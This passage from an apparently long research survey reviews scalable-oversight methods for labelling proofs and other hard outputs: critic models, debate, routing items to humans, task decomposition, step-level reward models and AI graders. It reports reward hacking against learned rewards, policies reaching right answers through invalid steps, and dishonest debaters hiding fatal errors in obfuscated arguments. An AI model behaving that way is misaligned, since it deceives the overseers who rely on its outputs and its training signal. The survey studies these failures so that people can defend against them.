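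CriticGPT also described bugs that did not exist. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs, but they also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The team therefore gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. These contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs contained fewer invented bugs but were no more comprehensive. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

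For proofs, a filter like this justifies rejections much better than passes. A labeller who refutes every claim in a critique knows only that the proof doesn't have those particular flaws, and must then either read the whole proof or trust that the critic missed nothing. Suppose the critic finds a real flaw in 90% of flawed proofs. A labeller who checks only the critic's claims, and always judges them correctly, will still pass the other 10%. That is as many as the unaided labeller passed in the earlier example, though the work takes far less time.

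Critics can find mistakes in labels that people already trust. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. But flagging is useful in itself, because a developer can choose which labels to pay to have checked again.

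The team lacked the resources to train one model on critique-assisted labels and another on ordinary ones, so it assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models. It acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent new biases into the labels. If every labeller reads comments from the same critic, their mistakes also become more correlated, so a second or third opinion adds less information. The tests used mostly short code, and the team did not study bugs spread across many lines. A proof can have a similar flaw, for example when the meaning of a symbol changes slightly between page one and page three.

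### AI notes for people judging proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues gave similar help to the judges of their 5,062 proofs. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs without help, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them a summary of each new proof, with notes on possible gaps and missing steps. The team instructed the model not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the notes made them significantly faster and better at detecting errors.

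The team worried that the notes might pull judges towards o4-mini's opinions. To check, it had o4-mini grade the proofs separately and compared how often its verdicts matched the judges' before and after they had the notes. The rate did not change significantly, so the team concluded that the notes had introduced no bias. It still left the notes out of experiments in which an AI judge chose among several proofs.

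This check could probably have detected a large bias but not a small one. Suppose an AI grader is right 85% of the time, independently of the judges. If the notes cut the judges' error rate from 7% to 4%, their agreement with the grader would rise by only about two percentage points. With several hundred proofs in the earlier group, chance alone could produce a change that large. The team also added harder problems when models did too well, which changed the mix during the project. Unchanged agreement is therefore equally weak evidence against bias and about accuracy. To measure either properly, a team would have to give the same proofs to some judges with notes and to others without them.

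*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did compare different amounts of help, though for general preference labels rather than proofs. The same labellers checked three similar sets of comparisons, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The table shows each model's average score over several standard tests.

| What the labellers had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
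| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written guidance for each comparison | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The AI-written guidance described the type of task, how subjective or controversial it was, and what a good reply should contain. Under the full procedure, labellers had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they were not allowed to leave the decision to the AI. In a separate test, AI models filtered comparisons on their own, and the score rose by only 0.1.

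The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the labellers started work, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Liu and colleagues measured reward models, not the accuracy of the labels, and their design can't separate the effect of the AI assistants from the effects of the search engines and the stricter rules. A labeller can settle many factual questions with one search or by running a program. In a proof, a search might confirm that a cited theorem exists, but the labeller would still have to check that its conditions hold.

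### Following one line of a debate

A labeller may also struggle to judge a critique, for example when a critic writes that a lemma fails and the proof's author replies that the critic has misread it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the argument continue. Two models take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each model is trained to win. The method depends on the paper's central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

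The game can save work. For example, Alice presents a ten-step proof, and Bob says it is wrong. Step seven is a false lemma, which states that f(x) = 1/x is bounded on the interval (0, 1).

1. Alice states exactly what her first five steps prove. Bob accepts this and disputes steps six to ten.
2. Alice states what she has proved by the end of step eight. Bob places the error in steps six to eight.
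3. Alice states what she has proved by the end of step seven. Bob places the error in steps six and seven.
4. Alice states what step six proves. Bob accepts it and disputes step seven.
5. The judge checks only whether step seven follows from the steps before it. Bob points to 1/x, and Alice loses.

If Alice's proof is sound, every step Bob could choose is valid, so he loses. A perfect Bob always finds an error if there is one, so Alice can win only with a sound proof. The judge can assess the whole proof by checking a single step, because Bob has an incentive to pick the weakest one.

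Each round roughly halves the disputed part, so 20 rounds are enough for a million steps. Lemmas can also nest. If step seven depends on a 50-page proof, Alice splits that proof into ten parts, and the debate continues inside one of them while the judge ignores the rest.

Irving and colleagues compared this with the standard classes of problems in complexity theory. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that answers yes or no. If one model proposes an answer x and H checks it, the system can solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With alternating moves, Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

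∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Alice can open with a statement and answer whatever Bob replies at each turn, so that H finally says yes. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues stressed that this is only an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly and people are not fast, reliable programs.

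Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. One side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single step. If the computation has s steps, each a simple logical operation, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits: log₂(s) to read which step the opponent chose, and three to check that step's output against its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. A step in a mathematical argument takes far longer to check than one logical operation, but the judge's work grows just as slowly with the length of the argument.

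### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, and they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

The problem can arise even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose the judge doesn't understand the test. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but neither debater knows which, so the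 honest debater, who has to name the false one, can only guess.

The judge then has no good rule for deciding who wins. Accepting every argument in which the opponent can't locate an error lets obfuscated arguments win, while rejecting every argument long enough to hide an error also rejects most correct proofs of hard theorems. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the dishonest debater's strategy is easy to carry out but forces the honest opponent to solve a very hard problem.

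In the original debate scheme, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But a polynomial number of steps can still be far too many in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge, yet far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. The debaters then have to split the short version into smaller and smaller questions, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

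*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the honest debater estimate the probability that each part is true, instead of naming the false part. In the example, the honest debater can give each of 100 ranges a 1% chance of containing a factor. These chances add up to one expected factor, which is consistent with the number not being prime. To gain much, the dishonest debater would have to name a range where the estimate is badly wrong, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is.

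The proof that this works assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. The quick test also gives the honest debater in the example a reason to doubt the conclusion. A long proof of a new theorem may have no comparable test, and a debater who can't find the false lemma may have no reason to suspect there is one.

### When debate improves labels

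Experiments give a more mixed picture than the theory. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers as right or wrong, the kind of label training needs. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known correct answers. One copy of the stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. Another copy critiqued the answer and could agree or disagree with it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the weaker model heard only from the copy that wrote the answer.

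The table shows how debate changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. It also shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
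| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to 7.3 points but was still clearly too large to be chance. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the rate at which judges passed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct ones. This kind of improvement matters for proofs because most mistakes in judging them are false passes.

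Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it is a useful warning that some judges did less checking of their own once a critic had responded.

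The exchanges after the opening statements added no measurable benefit. In the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit with less work. The problems may have been too easy to need the long exchanges in Irving and colleagues' theory, in which each round narrows the dispute.

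In the successful pairs, the judge also scored within three points of the critic's own score. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly, without a judge. A judge is still useful if the critic might mislead it, but these critics had no incentive to do so. The experiment used no human judges, and Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels.

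Earlier results were mixed. In Irving and colleagues' first test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debating programs chose the pixels. In later experiments, judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Debate beat consultancy in some of these, including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), because the debaters could quote passages that the judge would otherwise not have seen. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains.

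Debate is less helpful to someone judging a proof, because they can already see the whole proof. It can help only by directing their attention to the right line, which a good critique also does.

### Which items to send to a person

Even if an AI model judges better than people on average, people can still help by judging the items on which it is weakest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers, which had to be judged accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

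The team measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and recording how often the runs gave the most common verdict. Confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the workers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, although people judged only 15% of the sentences.

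Jain and colleagues then gave workers different kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made workers more accurate when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it and became less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked better. It raised individual workers' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. In a follow-up with more votes per sentence, this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

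In a later round, the pool of workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

If routing sent experts only 15% of 100,000 proofs, their work would fall from 250,000 hours to 37,500 at Hard2Verify's speed. But agreement between runs is a risky measure of confidence. If the AI misses a misused theorem in every run, it will approve the proof with full confidence, and no expert will read it. A developer would also need experts to read a random sample of the confidently approved proofs to find out how often this happens.

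Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried a wider range of tasks and had much less success. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, from tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups and the model often failed on different items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%, but no rule came close on average. Even when the researchers used hindsight to pick the best rule for each of 260 set-ups, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

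AI help also made people less useful as a check on the AI. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each, in random order and without confidence scores. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups answered 36.7% correctly, but groups with this help answered only 20.6% correctly. The groups with help were more accurate on items that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but a second form of help, using Google's Gemini, showed a similar drop.

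Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI less blindly when they had to make a decision before seeing its advice. A proof judge could work this way, but would have to spend the full hour on the proof before getting any help, losing most of the time the help was meant to save.

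## Experiments in which the checking is split into parts

Decomposition splits a task that is hard to judge into parts that are each easier to judge, whereas a person helped by an AI assistant still has to judge the whole output. Someone who can't assess a summary of a novel without reading the novel can assess a summary of one page, and someone who gets lost in a 20-step solution can often tell whether step seven follows from step six. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with books and mathematical solutions. The labels became affordable, but correct judgements of the parts did not always produce a correct judgement of the whole.

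### A novel in 200 pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the model couldn't read a whole book at once any more than a labeller could read one in a few minutes. The procedure went as follows:

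1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also saw its summaries of earlier passages, so that it had some idea of the story so far.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries and the model summarised the result, which left about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The model summarised the summaries again, usually in two more rounds, until a single summary covered everything.

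The task at every level is to turn a short text into a shorter one. To collect a comparison, the team picked one of these tasks, had the model write two summaries, and asked a labeller which was better. The labeller judged them only against the text the model had summarized, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with labellers also writing some summaries themselves for the first round of training.

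A passage took about two and a half minutes to read, and choosing between two summaries took another minute and a half. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes. Reading an entire book took over 12 hours, and writing a summary of it took another hour. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that collecting data on whole books would cost over 50 times more per item. The labour that produced about 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. The gap would be smaller if each reader wrote several summaries, but the team found it hard to get people to write distinct ones.

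Splitting the checking saves time only if labellers check a sample of the parts. With 200 passages at four minutes each, a labeller who compared two summaries of every passage would need over 13 hours, slightly longer than it takes to read the book. A sample is enough for training because the model applies what it learns from a few passages to all the others. Training on just the opening passages of each book, plus the one task that joins them, worked about as well as training on tasks from the whole book. This helps a developer a great deal in training a model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular summary is right, because the mistake could be in any of the 200 passages.

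### A hand in marriage

The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. They agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons between the model's summaries, so reading the whole book did not make their judgements unusually inconsistent. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, but just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, matching some of the human ones, and over 15% scored 5.

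Many of the faults came from summarizing each book in pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the model wrote that he was proposing marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted to dance. A labeller who saw only that passage would have had no reason to object. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also note that a detail in a mystery novel may turn out to matter 200 pages later, and that resentment can build up through incidents too small to include in a chapter summary.

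The method also allowed mistakes in lower-level summaries to pass into higher-level ones. Once the marriage proposal was in a low-level summary, labellers at the next level had to treat it as fact, and could have penalised a summary for leaving it out. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the output of any of the separate tasks. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they had to work from were less coherent. More training on the upper levels didn't help, and the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before. The team never established why.

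Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to consult the original text whenever a summary looked odd, but GPT-3's short input limit and the extra engineering required prevented this. Newer models can read a whole novel at once, but labellers still have to work from fragments.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Because a mathematical solution is divided into steps, developers can train a reward model on two kinds of labels. Outcome supervision uses labels for whether the final result is right, while process supervision uses labels for the steps, like those collected for Hard2Verify. When a problem has a known numerical answer, a program can produce outcome labels at almost no cost, but step labels need a person who can follow the argument.

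*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on word problems for schoolchildren. Labellers saw the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from there on counted as incorrect. The team dropped about a fifth of the data because some labellers agreed too little with others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

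The table shows two kinds of error. The last column covers only solutions that reached the right answer.

| How the model learned and chose its answer | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers; most common answer wins | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions; most common answer wins | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; outcome reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
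| Imitated human solutions; process reward model chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to how often the model's final answers were right. But the model rewarded only for right answers reached more of them by bad reasoning. In one solution, it worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the correct total for two days.

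The outcome reward model did surprisingly well in the last column. Although it was trained only on final answers, its predictions matched the step labels on 85% of steps and the outcome labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can compute the answer internally. If so, a developer can get much of the benefit of step labels without buying any. The researchers warn that this may hold only for mathematics with numerical answers, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right number. A proof problem states the conclusion in advance, so a bad proof can end with the same line as a good one, and a program that checks only the last line can't tell them apart.

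Even at this level, labellers disagreed about which solutions were flawed. The 19.8% in the first row is an average. It would be 7.9% if both labellers had to find an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

### A million step labels

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used contest-style problems from the MATH dataset and solutions by a model built on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or, if it was ambiguous, neutral. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to the answer. Before joining the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

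The project collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control questions and steps that labellers couldn't complete, the team trained on about 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions. It published the whole collection as PRM800K but didn't report how many hours the labelling took. At Hard2Verify's 16 minutes per step, 800,000 labels would take about 213,000 hours, although most MATH problems are easier than olympiad ones.

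At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step, and spent a lot of time on long, dull solutions that made no progress. The team then had them label finished solutions instead, stopping at the first step they marked negative. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to establish that a solution is wrong, so labelling steps up to the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. Stopping there also made the comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels fairer, because both give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

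Lightman and colleagues then had the reward model choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems not used in training. The model scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. The solution it chose had the right answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both the outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions available. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

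The researchers' explanation is that outcome labels provide very little information about hard problems. Most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds almost nothing to the reward model's training, while a label that marks six steps as correct and the seventh as wrong identifies where the mistake is.

This seems to contradict Uesato and colleagues, but Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels. They also ran a smaller experiment in which their best reward model, in place of people, labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. With equal numbers of solutions, step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made.

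The 78.2% result comes from using the reward model to choose among existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model against the reward model, so the experiment did not test whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

### Looking for solutions that fool the reward model

Labelling obvious mistakes mostly wastes a labeller's time, because the reward model would have caught them anyway. Lightman and colleagues therefore used active selection, which means choosing the items a model should learn most from. They sent labellers mainly convincing wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They repeated this ten times, retraining the reward model in between. In this phase, only 13% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, although 74% of the individual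 steps were correct.

Testing the benefit with human labellers would have meant paying for a second large dataset, so the researchers again used the large reward model in their place. A small model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers built one training set from the solutions this model rated most convincing, four-fifths of which had wrong answers, and another from solutions picked at random. The large model labelled both sets. Random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

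A stand-in for human labellers doesn't get tired, and people may find convincing mistakes harder to catch. By the earlier formula for random errors, the whole saving would disappear if a labeller who misjudges 5% of ordinary steps misjudged 22% of the selected ones. Retraining the small selecting model during the process was also unstable and brought no further gain, although the main project had relied on retraining.

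The selection works because a program can identify wrong solutions by their final answers, before anyone reads them. Proofs present a more basic obstacle because they have no such answer to check. A developer with 1,000 proofs of the same theorem can easily find the convincing ones, but has no comparable way to tell which of those are wrong.

### Step-level reward models after PRM800K

Few later projects bought step labels on the scale that OpenAI did, and most had AI models generate the labels instead. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call manual step labelling "time-consuming and infeasible".

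Human labels were still better for training models to find mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained reward models on labels from different sources and tested whether each could locate the first error in a solution. A model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100. A model trained on 860,000 examples labelled by an AI judge scored 46.5, and one trained on 860,000 examples labelled automatically from final answers scored 40.1. Even the best of these models located the first error in only 30% of flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

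The advantage vanished when the same models had to choose the best of eight solutions. The model trained on human labels picked a right answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for taking the most common answer. Part of the reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a reward model that correctly marks it down scores lower on this test. Developers therefore have little reason to pay for step labels if they care only about final answers, and much more if they want valid proofs.

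The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level rewards early in developing R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. They also concluded that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the policy exploits flaws in its reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned reward for helpfulness. For reasoning, DeepSeek relied on fixed rules that check the final answer and the format.

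Much of the field did the same. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits such rules with substantial progress in mathematics. It also describes step-level reward models spreading to images and to AI agents that carry out multi-stage tasks. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) reports that step scores for agents are open to reward hacking too, and *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on step-level models as the main reward "problematic". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours plausible steps over valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

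Researchers haven't abandoned the idea, because rewarding only the answer also has a weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that it teaches models to guess an answer and then check it, and suggests penalising bad reasoning as well. Nobody has yet run a controlled training experiment to test this.

### Twenty steps at 98% each

If a labeller judges each of a solution's 20 steps correctly 98% of the time, independently, they judge all 20 correctly only 67% of the time. To judge every step correctly in 95% of solutions, they would need to judge each step correctly about 99.7% of the time.

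How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. A labeller who wrongly fails 2% of sound steps will reject a third of all sound 20-step proofs. But if a labeller's only mistake is to miss 2% of flaws, a proof with one false step will pass 2% of the time, however long it is. People who judge proofs mostly err by missing flaws, so the 67% figure overstates the problem for human labels.

The problem is worse for a reward model that multiplies step scores together, as OpenAI's did. If every step scores 0.98, a sound solution scores 0.67 when written in 20 steps and 0.90 when written in five. A policy could therefore raise its reward by putting more into each step, and people find long, dense steps the hardest to check.

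Some flaws aren't in any single step. Suppose page one of a proof derives lemma A from lemma B, and page three derives lemma B from lemma A. Each derivation can be valid, so two labellers who each see one page would pass both, although the proof establishes neither lemma. Labellers can miss an omitted case in the same way. Someone has to check how the parts fit together, which for a proof means listing what each part assumes and proves. This takes much less time than reading every line, but it requires someone who understands the whole argument.

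Stopping at the first mistake can also leave a more serious one unlabelled. If a 20-step proof has a harmless arithmetic slip in step 3 and a misused theorem in step 12 that invalidates the proof, the labeller marks step 3 and stops, so the reward model learns nothing about the error in step 12. Uesato and colleagues asked for the first "major" mistake, but their definition covered any step containing incorrect information, so their labellers could have stopped at the slip too. To identify the fatal mistake, a labeller has to read to the end, which takes away the time saved by stopping early.

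### Small questions that are still hard

Splitting a proof into parts produces questions that mostly have right answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that this holds for AI safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines the plan to have AI agents do this research and then assess whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

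One part of such an assessment might be deciding how much can be inferred about a newer model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. This question is much narrower than whether the newer model is safe, but experts can still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up the assessment is still useful if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true.

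The disagreements recorded in *TASTE* suggest that it will often be only partly true. Asking separate questions would probably resolve disagreements caused by misreadings or overlooked earlier work. But if two researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, asking about that separately would show exactly where they disagree, and a developer still would not know which of them is right.

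Combining the answers can also go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper had a 20% chance of missing the problem, independently of the others, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and would all miss the problem if it were false, the chance that they all miss it is at least as high as the chance that the assumption is false, which might be 10%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident. Combining the checks is easier for a proof, which is valid if every step is valid and the steps fit together.

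### Experts who only rule things out

A task may also be hard because it spans several fields and no single person knows them all. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose asking each expert only about their own field. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the illness isn't a heart disease.

In their scheme, every question has K possible answers and each answer belongs to one expert's field. The developer picks one of the experts at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. Usually it isn't, so the developer learns one wrong answer. An AI that is right always avoids this answer, while an AI that is wrong avoids it by luck with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the answer that the expert ruled out, its accuracy is

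A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 90%, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the developer learns this without knowing the correct answer to any question.

The labels are weak, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

of these. That is about four in the example, but 71 when there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20% of the time, which is close to the conditions in one of the paper's own tests, on Japanese financial reports. Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models, and the results beat designs made by hand.

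The experiment used simulated experts rather than real cardiologists or financial analysts. Their replies were generated from the known answers to the questions, so they never made a mistake or hesitated over a case on the border between two fields. The method also needs multiple-choice questions, so it does not apply directly to proofs.

Splitting the checking could still suit a proof that combines, say, number theory and probability. A probabilist who finds a false step in the probability can reject the whole proof without understanding any of the number theory. To accept the proof, the developer needs approval from both specialists, and from someone who knows enough of both subjects to confirm that the number theorist relied on the same result the probabilist checked.

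## Experiments in which AI graders replace most human labels

Splitting a task makes each human judgement cheaper, but a developer still has to pay for many of them. Several teams have instead had AI models make nearly all the judgements, using people only to train those models and check samples of their work. An AI model that judges whether a proof or other output is correct is called a grader (many papers say "verifier"). Using a grader costs between a fraction of a cent and about 16 cents per proof, while Hard2Verify's human labels would cost $250 each at $100 an hour. With a saving this large, the case for graders depends mainly on how many flawed proofs they accept.

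### A six-cent comparison

The first experiments used short texts. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had Google's language model PaLM 2 choose the better summary in each pair, using Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They trained one reward model on these choices and another on the original human choices, then trained a policy against each. People preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-trained policy's 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. For helpful chat replies, the figures were 63% and 64%.

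The team estimated that an AI comparison cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's prices at the time for reading about 830 tokens and writing 61. It is doubled because the team ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the summaries to cancel out any preference for the one shown first. For the human figure, the team applied a commercial labelling service's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post and its two summaries.

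Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out the cost of training labellers, setting up the AI labelling, and hiring experts. For proofs, the cost of experts is the most important omission. At the same rate per word, comparing two 1,000-word proofs would cost $4.40, but an hour of a mathematician's time costs closer to $100. The calculation therefore greatly understates what a developer could save on proofs if the AI labels were good enough to use.

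In an early experiment at the Chinese company Tencent, *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to compare answers to many kinds of question. ChatGPT's choices matched human ones 78% of the time on open questions but only 56% of the time on mathematics, where random guessing would give 50%. After a model was trained on these labels, human evaluators preferred its answers more often in comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. The team attributed this to better style but worse correctness. Giving ChatGPT the answer key and having it compare final answers first raised its accuracy on mathematics to 80%, but proofs have no final answer to look up.

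### Step labels without labellers

Answer keys can also replace people in labelling steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this procedure:

1. Cut off a model's solution after the step that needs a label.
2. Have a second model finish the solution from there, eight times.
3. Label the step correct if at least one of the eight attempts reaches the known answer. A softer version of the label records the share of attempts that do.

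The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. It also labelled 160 steps from school word problems by hand, and the automatic labels matched 86% of the hand labels when the second model made four attempts.

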